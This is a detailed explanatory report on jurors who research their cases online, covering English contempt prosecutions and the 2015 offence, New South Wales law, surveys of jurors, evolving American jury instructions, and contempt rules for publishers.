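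The Sean Bell study came closest to testing whether people obey when told to avoid news. After each session, the researchers gave participants New York's standard instruction to avoid news about the case, and at the end they asked what coverage participants had seen. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod do not report the answers in their summary. Those answers could not have shown whether the instruction worked, because every participant received it and people may not admit to disobeying. A proper test would give the instruction to randomly chosen participants and record what all participants looked up over several days.

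An order not to search might work even though instructions to disregard fail, because jurors can choose not to search for a name but can't choose what they remember. Reactance might still tempt jurors to break a strict ban. The evidence on that comes mainly from surveys of real jurors, including English jurors who admitted searching the web.

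## English jurors who searched the web

### Printouts in the jury room

In February 2005 the Court of Appeal ruled on a trial in which an English juror had taken documents from the internet into the jury room. According to *Regina v Karakaya*, an online summary of the case, the juror obtained them after the jury had begun deliberating, and the jurors read and discussed them. The jury bailiff found the documents only after the trial. The judges could examine them despite the secrecy of jury deliberations because the documents came from outside the court. The court found the convictions unsafe and suggested that the Judicial Studies Board, which trained judges, consider new guidance on what to tell juries.

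A conviction can stand even if jurors saw outside documents. In 2007 the Court of Appeal upheld two convictions although jurors had downloaded material about the charges, because it saw no way the material could have harmed the defendants (*Regina v Marshall and Crump*). In 2008 it overturned a conviction after jurors had obtained information from the internet about the defendant's previous convictions. The judge had told them to disregard it. According to LCCSA's *R v Ketan Thakrar* (2008), a note by a London solicitors' association, the court found a real possibility that they had not done so, whereas American appeal courts usually presume that jurors follow such instructions.

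These appeals concerned the verdicts, not the punishment of jurors. In June 2011 the Solicitor General, a senior government lawyer, prosecuted a juror, Joanne Fraill, for contempt of court because she had contacted a defendant on Facebook. The court sentenced her to eight months in prison. Three weeks later, a judge in Luton mentioned the case to a new jury as a warning.

### Attorney General v Dallas

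One of the Luton jurors was Theodora Dallas, a psychology lecturer who had come to England from Greece in 1996. The defendant, Barry Medlock, was accused of helping to torture a man with caustic soda and boiling water. According to the High Court's judgment in *Attorney General v Dallas* (2012), the booklet and video for new jurors did not mention internet research, but the jury officer told jurors not to research the case or anyone involved in it. Notices in the jury rooms warned that doing so might be contempt. Before the prosecution opened its case on 4 July, the judge told the jurors "you do not go on the internet" and forbade them to do any research of their own.

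The next day, the judge decided how much the jury could hear about Medlock's past. Medlock had been convicted of joining in a 2007 assault on his then partner. He had also stood trial for rape alongside another man, who was convicted, but Medlock was acquitted. The judge let the jurors hear about the assault but not the rape charge. That evening Dallas found a newspaper report that mentioned the rape charge.

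She told the High Court that she had only wanted a Greek translation of "grievous", from the charge of causing grievous bodily harm. She said she had then searched for "Luton" and "crime" and come across the report by chance. The judges did not believe her. They noted that she remembered other details well but became hesitant when asked whether she had typed in Medlock's name.

Dallas's search came to light because, during deliberations on 6 July, another juror asked whether anyone had looked the case up. Others answered that the judge had forbidden it, but Dallas said she had done so. She kept talking about the rape allegation after jurors objected, and one who had told her to stop reported her to an usher after court that day. Dallas later said she would have told nobody if the subject had not come up.

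On 8 July the judge discharged the jury. At the retrial in October, the victim had to give evidence again for an entire day, and the second jury convicted Medlock. In January 2012, three judges found Dallas in contempt and sentenced her to six months in prison, of which she was to serve three. One of them was the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Judge, who had also sat in *Karakaya*. He wrote that prison was "virtually inevitable" for a juror who misused the internet.

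Her defence was partly that the judge had spoken so politely that she took the direction as advice. Her barrister also argued that disobeying a judge's direction to a jury, as opposed to a formal order, had never before been contempt. The court rejected the first argument and refused her permission to appeal to the Supreme Court on the second.

### Davey and Beard

Two more jurors tried similar arguments in the High Court in *Attorney General v Davey & Beard* (2013). Kasim Davey, 20, was on a jury trying a man for sexual activity with a child. On the bus home after the first day, he posted on Facebook that he had always wanted to harm a paedophile and could now do so within the law. One of his roughly 400 Facebook friends emailed the court. The judge removed Davey, and the trial went on with eleven jurors.

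Joseph Beard's web search ended a fraud trial in Kingston that was expected to last about two months. Beard, a juror, had just started a new job, his employer was unhappy about his absence, and he was losing income. He said he typed the defendants' names into Google to find out when the trial would end. The High Court found that he had wanted to know how many witnesses there might be and had looked up the number of investors. When he told another juror that there were about 1,800, the juror replied "No, No, No, No!" and reported him the next day. A defence lawyer pointed out that the jury might hear the figure in evidence anyway, but the same web page contained other information that the jury was not going to hear. The judge stopped the trial after five and a half weeks, by which time the prosecution and defence had spent more than £300,000.

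Contempt of this kind requires an act that creates a real risk of interfering with justice, and an intention to interfere. Drawing on *Dallas*, the High Court said that the prosecution would ordinarily prove both by showing four things:

1. The juror knew that the judge had directed the jury not to do something.
2. The juror understood that this was an order.
3. The juror deliberately disobeyed it.
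4. By doing so, the juror risked prejudicing the administration of justice.

Under this test, a juror can intend to interfere with justice without wanting to change the verdict. Beard wanted to get back to work, and the court accepted that he was under pressure. It still found that he had the necessary intention, because he knew that jurors had to decide the case on the evidence and that his search was inconsistent with that duty. Both men received two months in prison.

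Davey had argued that the judge told jurors not to discuss the case or research it but never told them not to post about it. The court called his explanation disingenuous, but it accepted that differences in the warnings made such arguments possible. It suggested that the committee on criminal procedure rules consider a standard written notice for every jury. It also noted that after Davey's removal, the judge had given the remaining jurors a direction against using the internet that was broader than human rights law allows.

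### The case for a new offence

In December 2013 the Law Commission recommended that Parliament make juror research a crime in its own right. It argued that a written notice would help with inconsistent warnings but leave other problems. Each judge's choice of words helped define what counted as contempt, so jurors in neighbouring courtrooms could be subject to different rules. If every judge used the same order, the courts would in effect be creating a new crime, which was Parliament's job. The Commission also argued that most people would understand the word "crime" more easily than "contempt", which meant little to them.

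The Commission also thought the procedure was unfair to accused jurors. Judges tried them without a jury, under civil rules of evidence. It was unclear whether they could get legal aid or had the usual bail rights, and they could appeal only to the Supreme Court. A new offence would give them an ordinary criminal trial. It would also let trial judges explain that Parliament had banned research, instead of threatening new jurors with prison while trying to win their trust. After the law changed, though, Scottish Legal News reported that some judges feared it would damage their relationship with juries.

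Media organisations liked the proposal partly because they preferred controls on jurors to orders removing their articles from the web. Critics replied that contempt already covered the conduct, that a new offence would not deter anyone, and that jurors would be less willing to report one another. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, said that jurors were already reluctant to do so because they did not want to get a colleague into trouble. The Law Commission concluded that renaming the wrong would make little difference to this reluctance. It was probably right, since Dallas and Fraill had already gone to prison under the old law.

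According to the Review Commission, the Court of Appeal asked it to investigate possible juror misconduct four times between 1998 and 2005, and at least 27 times from 2006 to the middle of 2012. Only about a fifth of the Commission's investigations concerned the internet or mobile phones, while about half concerned improper contact with people in the case or prior knowledge of them. Of the internet cases decided by then, only one had led the court to overturn a conviction.

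### What Parliament made criminal

The government broadly accepted the recommendations on jurors in July 2014, and the offences took effect on 13 April 2015. Under the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, a juror commits a crime by intentionally seeking information during the trial that they know, or have reason to know, is or may be relevant to the case. Seeking information includes searching an electronic database, asking a question, visiting a place, conducting an experiment and asking somebody else to do any of these. Relevant information includes facts about the people in the case, the judge, the lawyers, the law and court procedure. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both, and a prosecution requires the Attorney General's consent.

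Jurors may still ask the judge or one another questions, and may look something up for a reason unconnected with the case. A juror who passes on forbidden research commits a second offence. Of the Act's two other juror offences, one covers conduct like Davey's and the other covers disclosing deliberations.

Prosecutors no longer need to prove that a juror understood a judge's direction as an order, so Dallas's claim that she took it as advice would not help her now. Even the innocent search she described would be risky, because the meaning of "grievous" is part of the law relating to the case. Beard said he wanted to know when the trial would end, but that would not excuse him either, since he searched for the defendants by name.

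The government's package also allowed judges to order jurors to hand over their phones, and barred jurors convicted of these offences from serving again for ten years. Before that, some courts took phones for the whole day, some only during deliberations, and some not at all.

### New South Wales acted sooner

The Australian state of New South Wales made juror research an offence in December 2004, more than ten years before England. Stewart (2004) gave three recent cases as reasons in *Jury Amendment Bill*, a speech introducing the law for the state government. Within twelve months, the state's Court of Criminal Appeal had overturned a murder conviction and a conviction for sexual assault in company, both for juror misconduct. A judge in Sydney had also abandoned a trial after 24 court days because jurors had ignored directions not to search the internet, visit the crime scene or discuss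 the case with outsiders. The appeal court and a task force on juries had then recommended changes to the law.

Judges had first tried stronger warnings. According to the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Special Bulletin 9* (2004), the appeal court in the sexual assault case suggested telling jurors not to visit the scene or try private experiments. The government introduced its bill about five months after that bulletin, and the bill became law seven weeks later.

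The New South Wales law is also better designed for finding out what happened. A judge can question a juror on oath, and the juror must answer, but prosecutors cannot use the answers against the juror. In England, a judge who questions a suspected juror may have to stop to protect the juror's right against self-incrimination. The judge in Luton advised Dallas to say nothing until she had spoken to a lawyer.

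State prosecutors told the Law Commission in 2013 that they had not brought a single case under the 2004 law. Queensland had not used its offence either, and Victoria's prosecutors knew of two cases. Jill Hunter studied 20 criminal juries in New South Wales and found that judges had told fewer than half of them about the offence. The law is unlikely to deter jurors who haven't heard of it. New South Wales has since made its rules stricter. Mondaq's *The impact of juror misconduct on the right to a fair trial* gives the maximum sentence as five years, and Bhasin explains in *Own inquiries by a juror* that a judge must remove any juror who researches the case, whatever the motive.

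### What jurors admit

In a study published in 2010, Cheryl Thomas asked English jurors whether they had searched for their own cases. In ordinary trials, 5% admitted looking for information about the case on the internet during the trial. In high-profile trials, which lasted at least two weeks and received substantial coverage, 12% did. More said they had seen online media reports of the case, 13% in ordinary trials and 26% in high-profile ones, though some may have come across them while reading the news.

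For a second survey, published in 2013, Thomas's team questioned 239 jurors just after they had reached verdicts in 20 London cases, according to an article copied by News Sniffer. In Thomson Reuters' *Almost a quarter of jurors confused about rule on internet use* (2013), 23% of jurors misunderstood the rule. Their mistakes were very different:

| What jurors believed | Share |
|---|---|
| They could not use the internet at all, even for email | 16% |
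| There was no restriction on using the internet | 5% |
| They could research the case if it did not influence them | 2% |

Most of the confused jurors therefore thought the rule was stricter than it was. Some may have taken their judge literally, since the judge in Luton had said "you do not go on the internet". Only 7%, or about 17 people, held a belief that could lead them to research the case.

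Some jurors who understood the rule may still have broken it. In the second survey, 6% had looked up legal terms, up to 7% had looked for information about the lawyers, 1% had looked up the parties, and 1% had viewed the crime scene online. It is unclear from these figures whether searching had become less common since 2010, because the questions differed and 20 trials in one city may not be typical. Thomas regarded the 2010 figures as a minimum, because some jurors may not have admitted searching.

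Very few offenders seem to have been caught, even going by those minimum figures. *Jurors and internet* (ObiterJ, 2013), a legal blog post, cites 17,786 jury trials in England and Wales in 2011. With twelve jurors per trial, if 5% searched for their case, more than 10,000 jurors a year would have broken the rule. The Ministry of Justice's *Juror misconduct and strict liability contempt by publication* (2014) lists five contempt cases involving jurors over three years, of which only two, those of Dallas and Beard, were about online research.

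### Whether the offence deters

In its 2014 assessment, the ministry called the evidence on deterrence "mixed, and at best weak" and assumed that the offence would leave the number of cases about the same. It planned a review for 2019. The Law Commission argued that a few jurors breaking the law would not show that the offence had failed, because others might have obeyed. That is fair, but by the same reasoning, individual cases cannot show that it succeeded.

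English prosecutors have used the offence more than Australian prosecutors had used theirs by 2013. In December 2014, before the offence took effect, a juror named James Smith researched a defendant on his phone during a drugs trial in Liverpool. The courts dealt with him under the old law of contempt. According to the Law Gazette, he received a suspended sentence of nine months and a £900 fine, and the abandoned trial wasted about £80,000.

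Jason Carr was a juror in a trial for serious sexual offences in Chester in April 2022. He had a leaflet saying it was illegal to look for any information about the case. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Former Cheshire Police officer jailed for researching a defendant*, he searched for the defendant on his phone and laptop, and also for the Contempt of Court Act, so he probably knew the law might punish him. He tried to persuade other jurors that they could do background research, and two of them sent the judge a note. The judge discharged the jury, and vulnerable witnesses had to testify again. Carr pleaded guilty in 2023 and received six months in prison, the same sentence as Dallas.

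In October 2025 a judge jailed Paul Richards, 65, for four months. While serving as a juror in a Cardiff murder trial, he had read a *Guardian* article about joint enterprise, the law on when a person is guilty of a crime that someone else carried out. About a week into the trial, an usher overheard him telling other jurors about it. The court had to find a new jury, which convicted one man of murder. Rayo's *Jail for Cardiff juror who did his own research into murder trial* (2025) quotes Judge Tracey Lloyd-Clarke as saying that the research might never have come to light without the usher.

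Dallas, Beard, Smith, Carr and Richards all told other jurors what they had found. The threat of punishment may encourage jurors who search to keep quiet about it. Carr's fellow jurors reported him, so the offence has not stopped every juror from reporting a search. But in Thomas's 2013 survey, jurors were less willing to report misuse of the internet than bullying or possible jury tampering.

The number of abandoned trials tells us little about how often jurors search the web, because the reason a trial was abandoned may not be public. *Attorney General to consider action against juror* (Higgens, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a judge in Sheffield stopped a trial involving serious sexual allegations after 22 days and referred a juror to the Attorney General. The court did not make public what the juror was alleged to have done, so the case may have had nothing to do with research.

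Richards's case also suggests that jurors' conduct depends on more than fear of punishment. His lawyer said that he took his oath very seriously, struggled with the law and should have spoken up. In The Justice Gap's *Juror jailed after collapsing murder trial by researching ‘joint enterprise’* (2025), the campaigner Jan Cunliffe pointed out that judges had misinterpreted joint enterprise for 32 years. The juror in the 2011 appeal who found a wrong account of the law online had also been looking up joint enterprise. The judge was right that jurors should not learn the law from a journalist, but jurors who find the judge's explanation too hard need an easy way to ask for a better one. In Thomas's second survey, 49% wanted more guidance on what to do if they were confused about a legal issue. Every juror who had received written directions on the law found them helpful, and 85% of the others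 said they would have liked them.

Scottish Legal News' *New inquiry launched into support for jurors in England and Wales* reported on 31 July 2026 that a House of Lords committee had begun asking how jury service affects jurors' health and what support they need, though not specifically why they do research. At the time, Parliament was also considering the Courts and Tribunals Bill, which would reduce the number of jury trials.

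## American jury instructions for phones and the web

American courts responded to jurors who searched the web mainly by rewriting judges' instructions to juries, whereas Parliament created a criminal offence.

### The trials of 2009

In March 2009, a jury in Florida was deliberating after nearly eight weeks of a federal drug trial when one juror told the judge, William Zloch, that another had admitted researching the case online. The defence lawyer, Peter Raben, hoped Zloch could save the trial by removing that juror. But Zloch questioned the others and found eight more had done the same. They had Googled the lawyers and the defendant, read news reports, checked definitions on Wikipedia and looked for evidence that Zloch had excluded. He declared a mistrial. Schwartz (2009), who reported the case in the *New York Times*, relayed one juror's explanation: "Well, I was curious." According to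 PRI (2009), Schwartz began looking into the subject after he himself Googled a defendant's name while in a jury pool in Newark.

In 2003, a Colorado appeals court had already thrown out a verdict over a juror's use of the internet, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Courts In Colorado, Maryland, New Jersey, Florida Declare Mistrials*. By 2009, though, many jurors carried phones with internet access.

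At the end of 2010, Reuters Legal found at least 90 verdicts since 1999 that had been challenged because of a juror's internet use, according to its analysis republished in iTnews' *As jurors go online, US trials go off track*. Judges ordered a new trial or overturned the verdict in 28 of those cases, 21 of them since January 2009. *Juror and Jury Use of New Media* (Hannaford-Agor, Rottman and Waters, 2012) compares these figures with the roughly 450,000 jury trials held in the United States from 2008 to 2010, which makes such misconduct look very rare. But Reuters counted only court decisions about challenged verdicts that appeared in the legal database Westlaw, so a trial that ended before a verdict, like the one in Florida, would not normally have been counted.

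### Three versions of the federal instruction

In December 2009 a committee of the Judicial Conference approved a model instruction on phones and the web, which went to all federal district judges in late January for optional use. Courtex (2010), a legal blog, printed the full text. Under the instruction, jurors must not "search the internet, websites, blogs" for information about the case or discuss it through a long list of devices and services. The committee believed that jurors would understand the ban better, and follow it, if judges listed these devices and services.

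In the Digital Media Law Project's *Federal Courts to Jurors on Social Media*, media lawyer Eric Robinson predicted that the list in the text would become outdated, noting that MySpace was already no longer the leading social network. He was more worried that judges would give jurors almost no reason for the ban. New York's judges already gave reasons, explaining, for example, that a juror who visits a place mentioned in testimony becomes a witness, possibly a mistaken one, whom neither side can correct.

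The committee has revised the instruction twice since then:

| Version | Services listed | When the judge gives it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Twitter, Facebook, My Space, LinkedIn, YouTube | Before the trial and at its close |
| June 2012 | The same, plus Google+ | Also at the end of each day |
| June 2020 | Twitter, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, YouTube, WhatsApp, Snapchat | Also during voir dire and every morning |

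The 2012 revision followed a survey in which judges recommended frequent reminders and better explanations. The survey also found that judges who learned of misconduct had usually heard about it from another juror. The Judicial Conference's *Proposed Model Jury Instructions* (2012) therefore has the judge tell jurors to report one another. The committee also added a ban on "any similar technology", including technology the judge hasn't mentioned. At the close of the case, the judge explains that online information may be wrong and that a juror who relies on it may decide the case on information the other jurors and the parties don't have.

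Robinson complained again, in the Digital Media Law Project's *The Feds Try Again, But Just Won't Say Why*, that the federal text gave no reasons. He overlooked the reasons in the closing passage, but he had a point, because jurors heard them only after spending every evening of the trial at home with their phones. In U.S. Courts' *Revised Jury Instructions Hope to Deter Juror Use of Social Media* (2012), the committee's chair said that the new guidelines would also tell jurors about consequences such as mistrials and wasted time, but the instructions mention neither.

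By 2020 the committee also worried that jurors might come across information without looking for it. The FBA San Diego Chapter's *New Federal Jury Instructions Strengthen Social Media Cautions* (2020) reprints the official announcement, which explains that jurors now see more pop-up notifications and that people use social media more skilfully to spread disinformation. Under the new text, judges warn jurors about fake accounts, targeted advertising and foreign governments. Jurors must ignore any pop-up about the case and tell the judge if they see one.

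The 2012 version's opening note had already recommended a reminder each evening, although the announcement describes that version as recommending reminders only at the beginning and end of a trial. The change was that the committee now wrote the reminders out for judges to read. The Judicial Conference's *Proposed Model Jury Instructions* (2020) also moved much of the explanation to the start of the trial. The judge tells jurors that the Constitution guarantees an impartial jury, and that a witness who is not supposed to know what has happened in court might see a juror's post.

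The judge then asks every morning whether anyone has learned or shared anything about the case outside court, even by accident. Judge Blythin at first refused to ask Sam Sheppard's jurors a similar question. Jurors may be reluctant to raise a hand in open court, so the committee suggested letting them speak privately to court staff or having the judge question them one at a time.

Judges adapt the model instructions to their own courts. Fran Gull, a state judge in Indiana, told The Indiana Lawyer in 2020 that she would add pop-ups to the things she warns jurors about. Jon DeGuilio, the chief federal judge in northern Indiana, had already adopted the new text. Jurors there cannot use their phones in the courthouse, but he said that ultimately "we rely on their integrity".

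### Why judges list products, and why the lists age

A general ban on research leaves jurors to work out what counts as research. In September 2010 a Florida appeals court overturned a manslaughter conviction because the jury foreman had looked up "prudent" in an online dictionary on an iPhone. Many people would not consider looking up a word to be research. But a list of banned activities can also mislead jurors if they assume that anything not on it is allowed. The following month Susan Dennis, a prospective juror in a Seattle robbery case, wrote on her blog that the judge had told people not to tweet but had "made no mention" of blogging. In the same post she called the prosecutor "Mr. Cheap Suit". The judge removed her from the jury pool.

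Early state lists varied widely. In May 2010 New Jersey amended its civil instruction to cover text messages, instant messages, blogs, Twitter, Facebook and Myspace, and banned online research about the issues, parties, lawyers and witnesses. Internet For Lawyers' *New Jersey Model Jury Instructions Amended to Specifically Keep Jurors From Tweeting* compares this with the instruction that Florida judges gave juries before deliberations, which dealt mainly with communication and mentioned only Twitter by name. Florida's instruction would have done little to prevent the searches that ended Judge Zloch's trial. New Jersey's was too broad in places. It included the words "You should not go on the Internet", which a literal-minded juror could take as a ban on checking email, as some of Thomas's English jurors had done with their own rule.

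New Mexico's Supreme Court approved civil jury instruction 13-110 in 2005 and amended it in June 2008, March 2011 and December 2022. The official history gives only the dates and order numbers, but two published wordings show how the instruction's list of prohibitions changed. *Jury Instructions for the Modern Age*, a survey of state instructions from about 2011, includes one of them. That version bars jurors from investigating the case, "including on the internet", from using a computer or phone to research or comment on the trial, and from texting or using social networks.

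The other wording is in the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Jury Instructions* (2025). By then the devices included smartphones. The text listed Google, Safari, Yahoo and Wikipedia as search engines, and Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter, YouTube and Snapchat as social networks. It also stated that the rules applied 24 hours a day, seven days a week.

This list is much clearer than a ban on "research", but it soon became outdated. ChatGPT came out a month before the 2022 amendment took effect, and Twitter changed its name to X about seven months after. In March 2025, the committee responsible for the instruction proposed adding AI to it. The list was also slightly wrong from the start, since Safari is a web browser and Wikipedia is an encyclopedia.

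New Mexico's list of social networks ends with "any and all others", so it still covers new services. An outdated list is less helpful, though, because jurors no longer hear the names of the things they use every day. Robinson thought that judges could easily keep their lists current, but New Mexico went more than eleven years between its last two amendments, and the federal committee went eight. The 4th Judicial District Court's *Jury Service* page still warns jurors about My Space and the Blackberry. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has updated its *3.2 Consideration of Evidence* to read "the platform 'X' formerly known as Twitter".

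### What judges and jurors report

The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, has twice surveyed district judges about jurors who use social media. About half of the judges replied each time. Dunn (2011), in *Jurors’ Use of Social Media During Trials and Deliberations*, reported the first survey, and Dunn (2014), in *Jurors’ and Attorneys’ Use of Social Media During Voir Dire*, reported a second, from November 2013:

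| | 2011 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who replied | 508 | 494 |
| Had detected jurors using social media | 6% | 7% |
| Reminded jurors at several points in the trial | 53% | 70% |
| Explained the reason for the ban | 62% | 74% |
| Called their precautions "very successful" | 52% | 68% |
| Had no way of knowing whether jurors obeyed (of those who explained their answer) | 79% | 89% |

Judges became more confident that their precautions worked, but more of those who explained their answers said they could not tell. Dunn concluded that social media use had not become more common. However, the 2013 question covered only the previous two years and the 2011 question had no time limit, so use could have increased even though the percentages were similar.

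Judges' reports are bound to undercount misconduct, because a judge learns about it only when somebody reveals it. Of the 28 judges who explained in 2011 how they had found out, 13 had heard from another juror and only two had seen a juror using a device in court. Jurors do not always report one another. Seth McDowell, who served on a jury in Albuquerque, told Schwartz that a fellow juror had admitted Googling the defendant. McDowell considered telling the judge but decided against it, and no other juror spoke up.

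The surveys also asked mainly about communication, although a search at home is much harder to detect than a public post. In 2011 nine judges said that jurors had used Google+, a social network that had just launched, but Dunn concluded from their comments that the judges probably meant the search engine.

Hannaford-Agor, Trochesset and colleagues also asked about juror research in *Jurors and New Media* (2021), a survey of 451 judges and 376 lawyers for the National Center for State Courts. Of the judges, 72% said they had never encountered an incident. In Thomas's English survey, by contrast, 5% of jurors in ordinary trials admitted looking for information about their case. If American jurors did the same, each independently, nearly half of all twelve-person juries would include at least one who had searched. Those are large assumptions, but if they hold, most judges with several years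 of jury trials behind them would have presided over at least one such case without knowing it.

Asking American jurors has not settled the question. For the 2012 study, Hannaford-Agor, Rottman and Waters gave confidential questionnaires to jurors in 15 civil and criminal trials as soon as they had reached a verdict. None admitted to online misconduct, but 10% admitted discussing the case with other jurors too early, and 6% admitted talking about it with family or friends. Another question found that 28% would have liked to research the case online. Among 506 people who had been in the jury pools, 44% would have liked to look up legal terms and 26% the case itself.

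Hannaford-Agor and colleagues took the jurors' admissions about talking to family and friends as a sign that they were fairly candid. But a juror might admit talking to a spouse and still hide a search, especially after repeated warnings from the judge. The sample was also small, and every judge who took part was already worried about the problem. The researchers said the results justified "cautious optimism" but were too limited to base policy on.

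They also explained why nobody had run a proper experiment. Mock jurors know the defendant is fictional, so they have no reason to search for the name, and no court would let real jurors research a case for a study. A randomised comparison of two warnings might still be possible. Arizona's Supreme Court had earlier let the same centre randomly assign real civil juries to different rules on discussing the evidence before deliberations.

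Amy St. Eve, a federal judge in Illinois, ran the largest survey of American jurors on this subject. In 2011 she began asking jurors, after their service, whether they had felt tempted to communicate about the case on social media and, if so, what had stopped them. *Ensuring an Impartial Jury in the Age of Social Media* (St. Eve and Zuckerman, 2012) reported the first answers, soon after the Arkansas Supreme Court had reversed a death sentence because a juror tweeted during deliberations. *More from the #Jury Box* (St. Eve, Burns and Zuckerman, 2014) reported replies from 583 federal and state jurors. Forty-seven had felt tempted, and 41 of those credited the judge's instruction with stopping them, sometimes indirectly by mentioning their oath.

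St. Eve and colleagues concluded that instructions are the most effective tool courts have, though they called their survey unscientific. The answers suggest that jurors listen to the warning and remember it. But every juror had heard the warning, so there was no comparison group, and most were answering a questionnaire from the judge who had given it. The survey also did not ask whether they had searched online.

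### What happens after a breach

American judges seldom punish jurors who break these rules. Of the 30 federal judges who had detected jurors using social media in 2011, nine removed the juror, eight warned the juror but let them stay, and four declared a mistrial. Only one held a juror in contempt, and one imposed a fine. In 2013 warnings were much more common. No judge listed a mistrial among the actions taken, but in a separate answer one described a mistrial after a juror Googled definitions from the jury instructions.

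The judge first holds a hearing to find out what the juror did, what information the juror found, and whether other jurors heard it. Under the usual legal test, as Hannaford-Agor and colleagues describe it, the complaining party must show that outside information about the case reached a juror and probably influenced the verdict, or would have influenced a typical juror. The other side can then try to prove that the information did no harm. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove this beyond reasonable doubt. Courts disagree about whether to rely on jurors' accounts of their own thinking or to ask how a reasonable juror would have reacted.

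The remedies depend on when the judge finds out. During the trial, a judge can tell the jury to disregard the information, replace the juror with an alternate (a spare juror who has heard the same evidence), or carry on with fewer jurors. If the information has spread too far, the judge can declare a mistrial. After the verdict, the only remedy is a new trial. In just over half of the 260 written court opinions in the 2021 study, the trial judge learned of the incident only after the trial.

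In about two-thirds of those opinions, the trial judge had found either no misconduct or no harm to either side. The judges and lawyers in the survey reported about 200 cases, mostly discovered during a trial. An alternate replaced the juror in 60 of them, and 21 ended in a mistrial. Early court opinions tended to assume that any outside information was harmful. More recent ones mostly reserve mistrials and new trials for clearly prejudicial information, which saves many trials but makes the outcome depend on how well the judge investigates.

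A judge cannot simply replace a juror who has shared online research with the others, as a civil trial in Los Angeles showed in June 2026. Maria Avila, a former housekeeper for the singer Chris Brown, was suing over an attack by a large security dog at Brown's home, which she says left her disfigured. *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct* (Curcio, 2026) reports that Brown was about to testify as the first witness when Judge Huey Cotton announced that a juror had searched the internet, "and not only that, but he also shared it". Cotton declared a mistrial.

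Cotton did not say what the juror had found. The juror could have found Brown's 2009 felony assault case involving the singer Rihanna, which Cotton had barred anyone from mentioning in court. He had already dismissed several prospective jurors who knew about that case and felt they could not be impartial. The breach came to light before any witness had testified, so the court lost far less time than the eight weeks lost in Florida. Cotton began choosing a new jury the same day from a separate group of prospective jurors who were already at the courthouse.

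## Limits on publishers and the removal of online material

American judges can forbid jurors to search for a defendant online, but they have almost no power over what a search would find. Courts in England, Australia and New Zealand can punish publishers and sometimes order websites to take material down.

### The Contempt of Court Act 1981

In England and Wales, under the *Contempt of Court Act 1981*, a publisher commits contempt by creating a "substantial risk" that a case "will be seriously impeded or prejudiced". Lawyers call this strict liability because the publisher need not intend any harm. Courts treat any risk that is not remote as substantial, according to a Law Commission passage quoted in the Criminal Bar Association's *CBA Response to the Law Commission Consultation 'Contempt of Court'* (2024). The maximum penalty is two years in prison and an unlimited fine. Only a court or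 the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, can start a case or allow one.

The rule applies only while proceedings are active. Under Schedule 1 of the Act, a criminal case becomes active when police arrest someone, when a court issues a warrant or summons, or when prosecutors bring a charge, whichever comes first. It stops being active when the defendant is acquitted or sentenced, or when the case is dropped. A newspaper may therefore be in contempt if it prints a man's criminal record the day after his arrest, but the rule does not apply if it does so the day before.

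Publishers have three main defences. They may publish fair, accurate and prompt reports of what happens in open court, unless the judge postpones reporting. They may discuss matters of public interest if any risk to a particular case is "merely incidental". They are not liable if they took all reasonable care and had no reason to suspect that a case was active, but they must prove this.

In *Attorney General v MGN*, a case from the 1990s, Lord Justice Schiemann set out ten principles for applying the test, which the Law Commission quoted in 2013. A court considers how likely a potential juror was to see the item, how it would have struck an ordinary reader and, above all, what effect would remain at the trial after the juror had heard days of evidence and the judge's directions. English law thus relies heavily on jurors forgetting what they read and following instructions, although in experiments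 delay has had mixed results and instructions have worked poorly.

Courts also look at each publication separately, so a wave of hostile coverage can make a fair trial impossible without any one newspaper being in contempt. In the MGN case, a judge had halted the prosecution of Geoffrey Knights, the partner of a television actress, because of press coverage, yet the High Court found none of the newspapers in contempt. Judges seldom halt trials for this reason. According to English PEN's *Maintaining the authority and impartiality of the judiciary*, one judge decided that police officers accused over the wrongful convictions of the Birmingham Six could not get a fair trial after vitriolic reporting. But appeal judges upheld the convictions of the murderer Rosemary West and the cleric Abu Hamza despite sensational coverage.

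### Old articles, new publishers and foreign sites

When Parliament passed the Act, an article printed before an arrest soon became hard to find, but an article published online stays as easy to read as on the day it appeared.

In *HM Advocate v Beggs (No 2)*, a Scottish court held that online publication lasts for as long as people can open the page. An article could therefore become a contempt when police arrested its subject, even if it had been lawful when written years earlier. Mr Justice Fulford took the same view in England in 2012, before the trial of Simon Harwood, a police officer charged with manslaughter over the death of Ian Tomlinson at a London protest. Fulford ordered Mail Online to take material down, reasoning that anyone searching for news of the trial would get old and new reports mixed together.

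Jurors could come across such reports without looking for them, as in the Law Commission's example of a juror who looks up the court's address and finds news stories about cases heard there. But the *Beggs* rule was hard on publishers, since a news organisation would have to keep checking its whole archive against new arrests. It could rarely claim not to know about an arrest that its own reporters had covered.

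The Act also assumed that publishers were few and easy to find. A blogger may be anonymous, and the company hosting the blog is probably liable only if somebody tells it about the page and the case and it then fails to act quickly. The liability of search engines is less certain. In a 2009 defamation case, an English judge decided that Google did not publish its search results, because nobody at the company helped produce them. The Commission could not find a workable definition of when a post to a limited group, such as a tweet to 1,000 followers, reaches "a section of the public", and left the courts to decide case by case.

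Some individuals now reach more people than many newspapers do. In 2018 Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, a far-right activist known as Tommy Robinson, live-streamed from outside a Leeds court about a trial that the judge had banned anyone from reporting until linked trials ended. About 1.2 million people liked or followed Yaxley-Lennon's Facebook page, according to the 2019 judgment published by the National Archives. The High Court found him in contempt and sent him to prison.

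An English court could act against Yaxley-Lennon because he was in England. If a blogger and the company hosting the blog are both abroad, an English judge can do little about either. Storing material abroad does not always protect a publisher, though. In a 2010 racial-hatred case, English courts dealt with people who had uploaded material from Britain to an overseas server. The Law Commission thought jurisdiction too large a problem for a project on contempt and recommended a separate study.

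### The archive clauses that Parliament dropped

In 2012 the Law Commission suggested counting only the moment of first publication, which would have reversed *Beggs*, and giving courts a new power to order the temporary removal of older material. Most respondents agreed that *Beggs* was wrong or that the law should change. In its final report in December 2013, the Commission instead recommended writing the *Beggs* rule into the Act but exempting anything first published before a case became active. The exemption would end once the Attorney General told the publisher that the case had begun and where the page was. If the publisher then kept the page up, the trial judge could hold a hearing and order its temporary removal.

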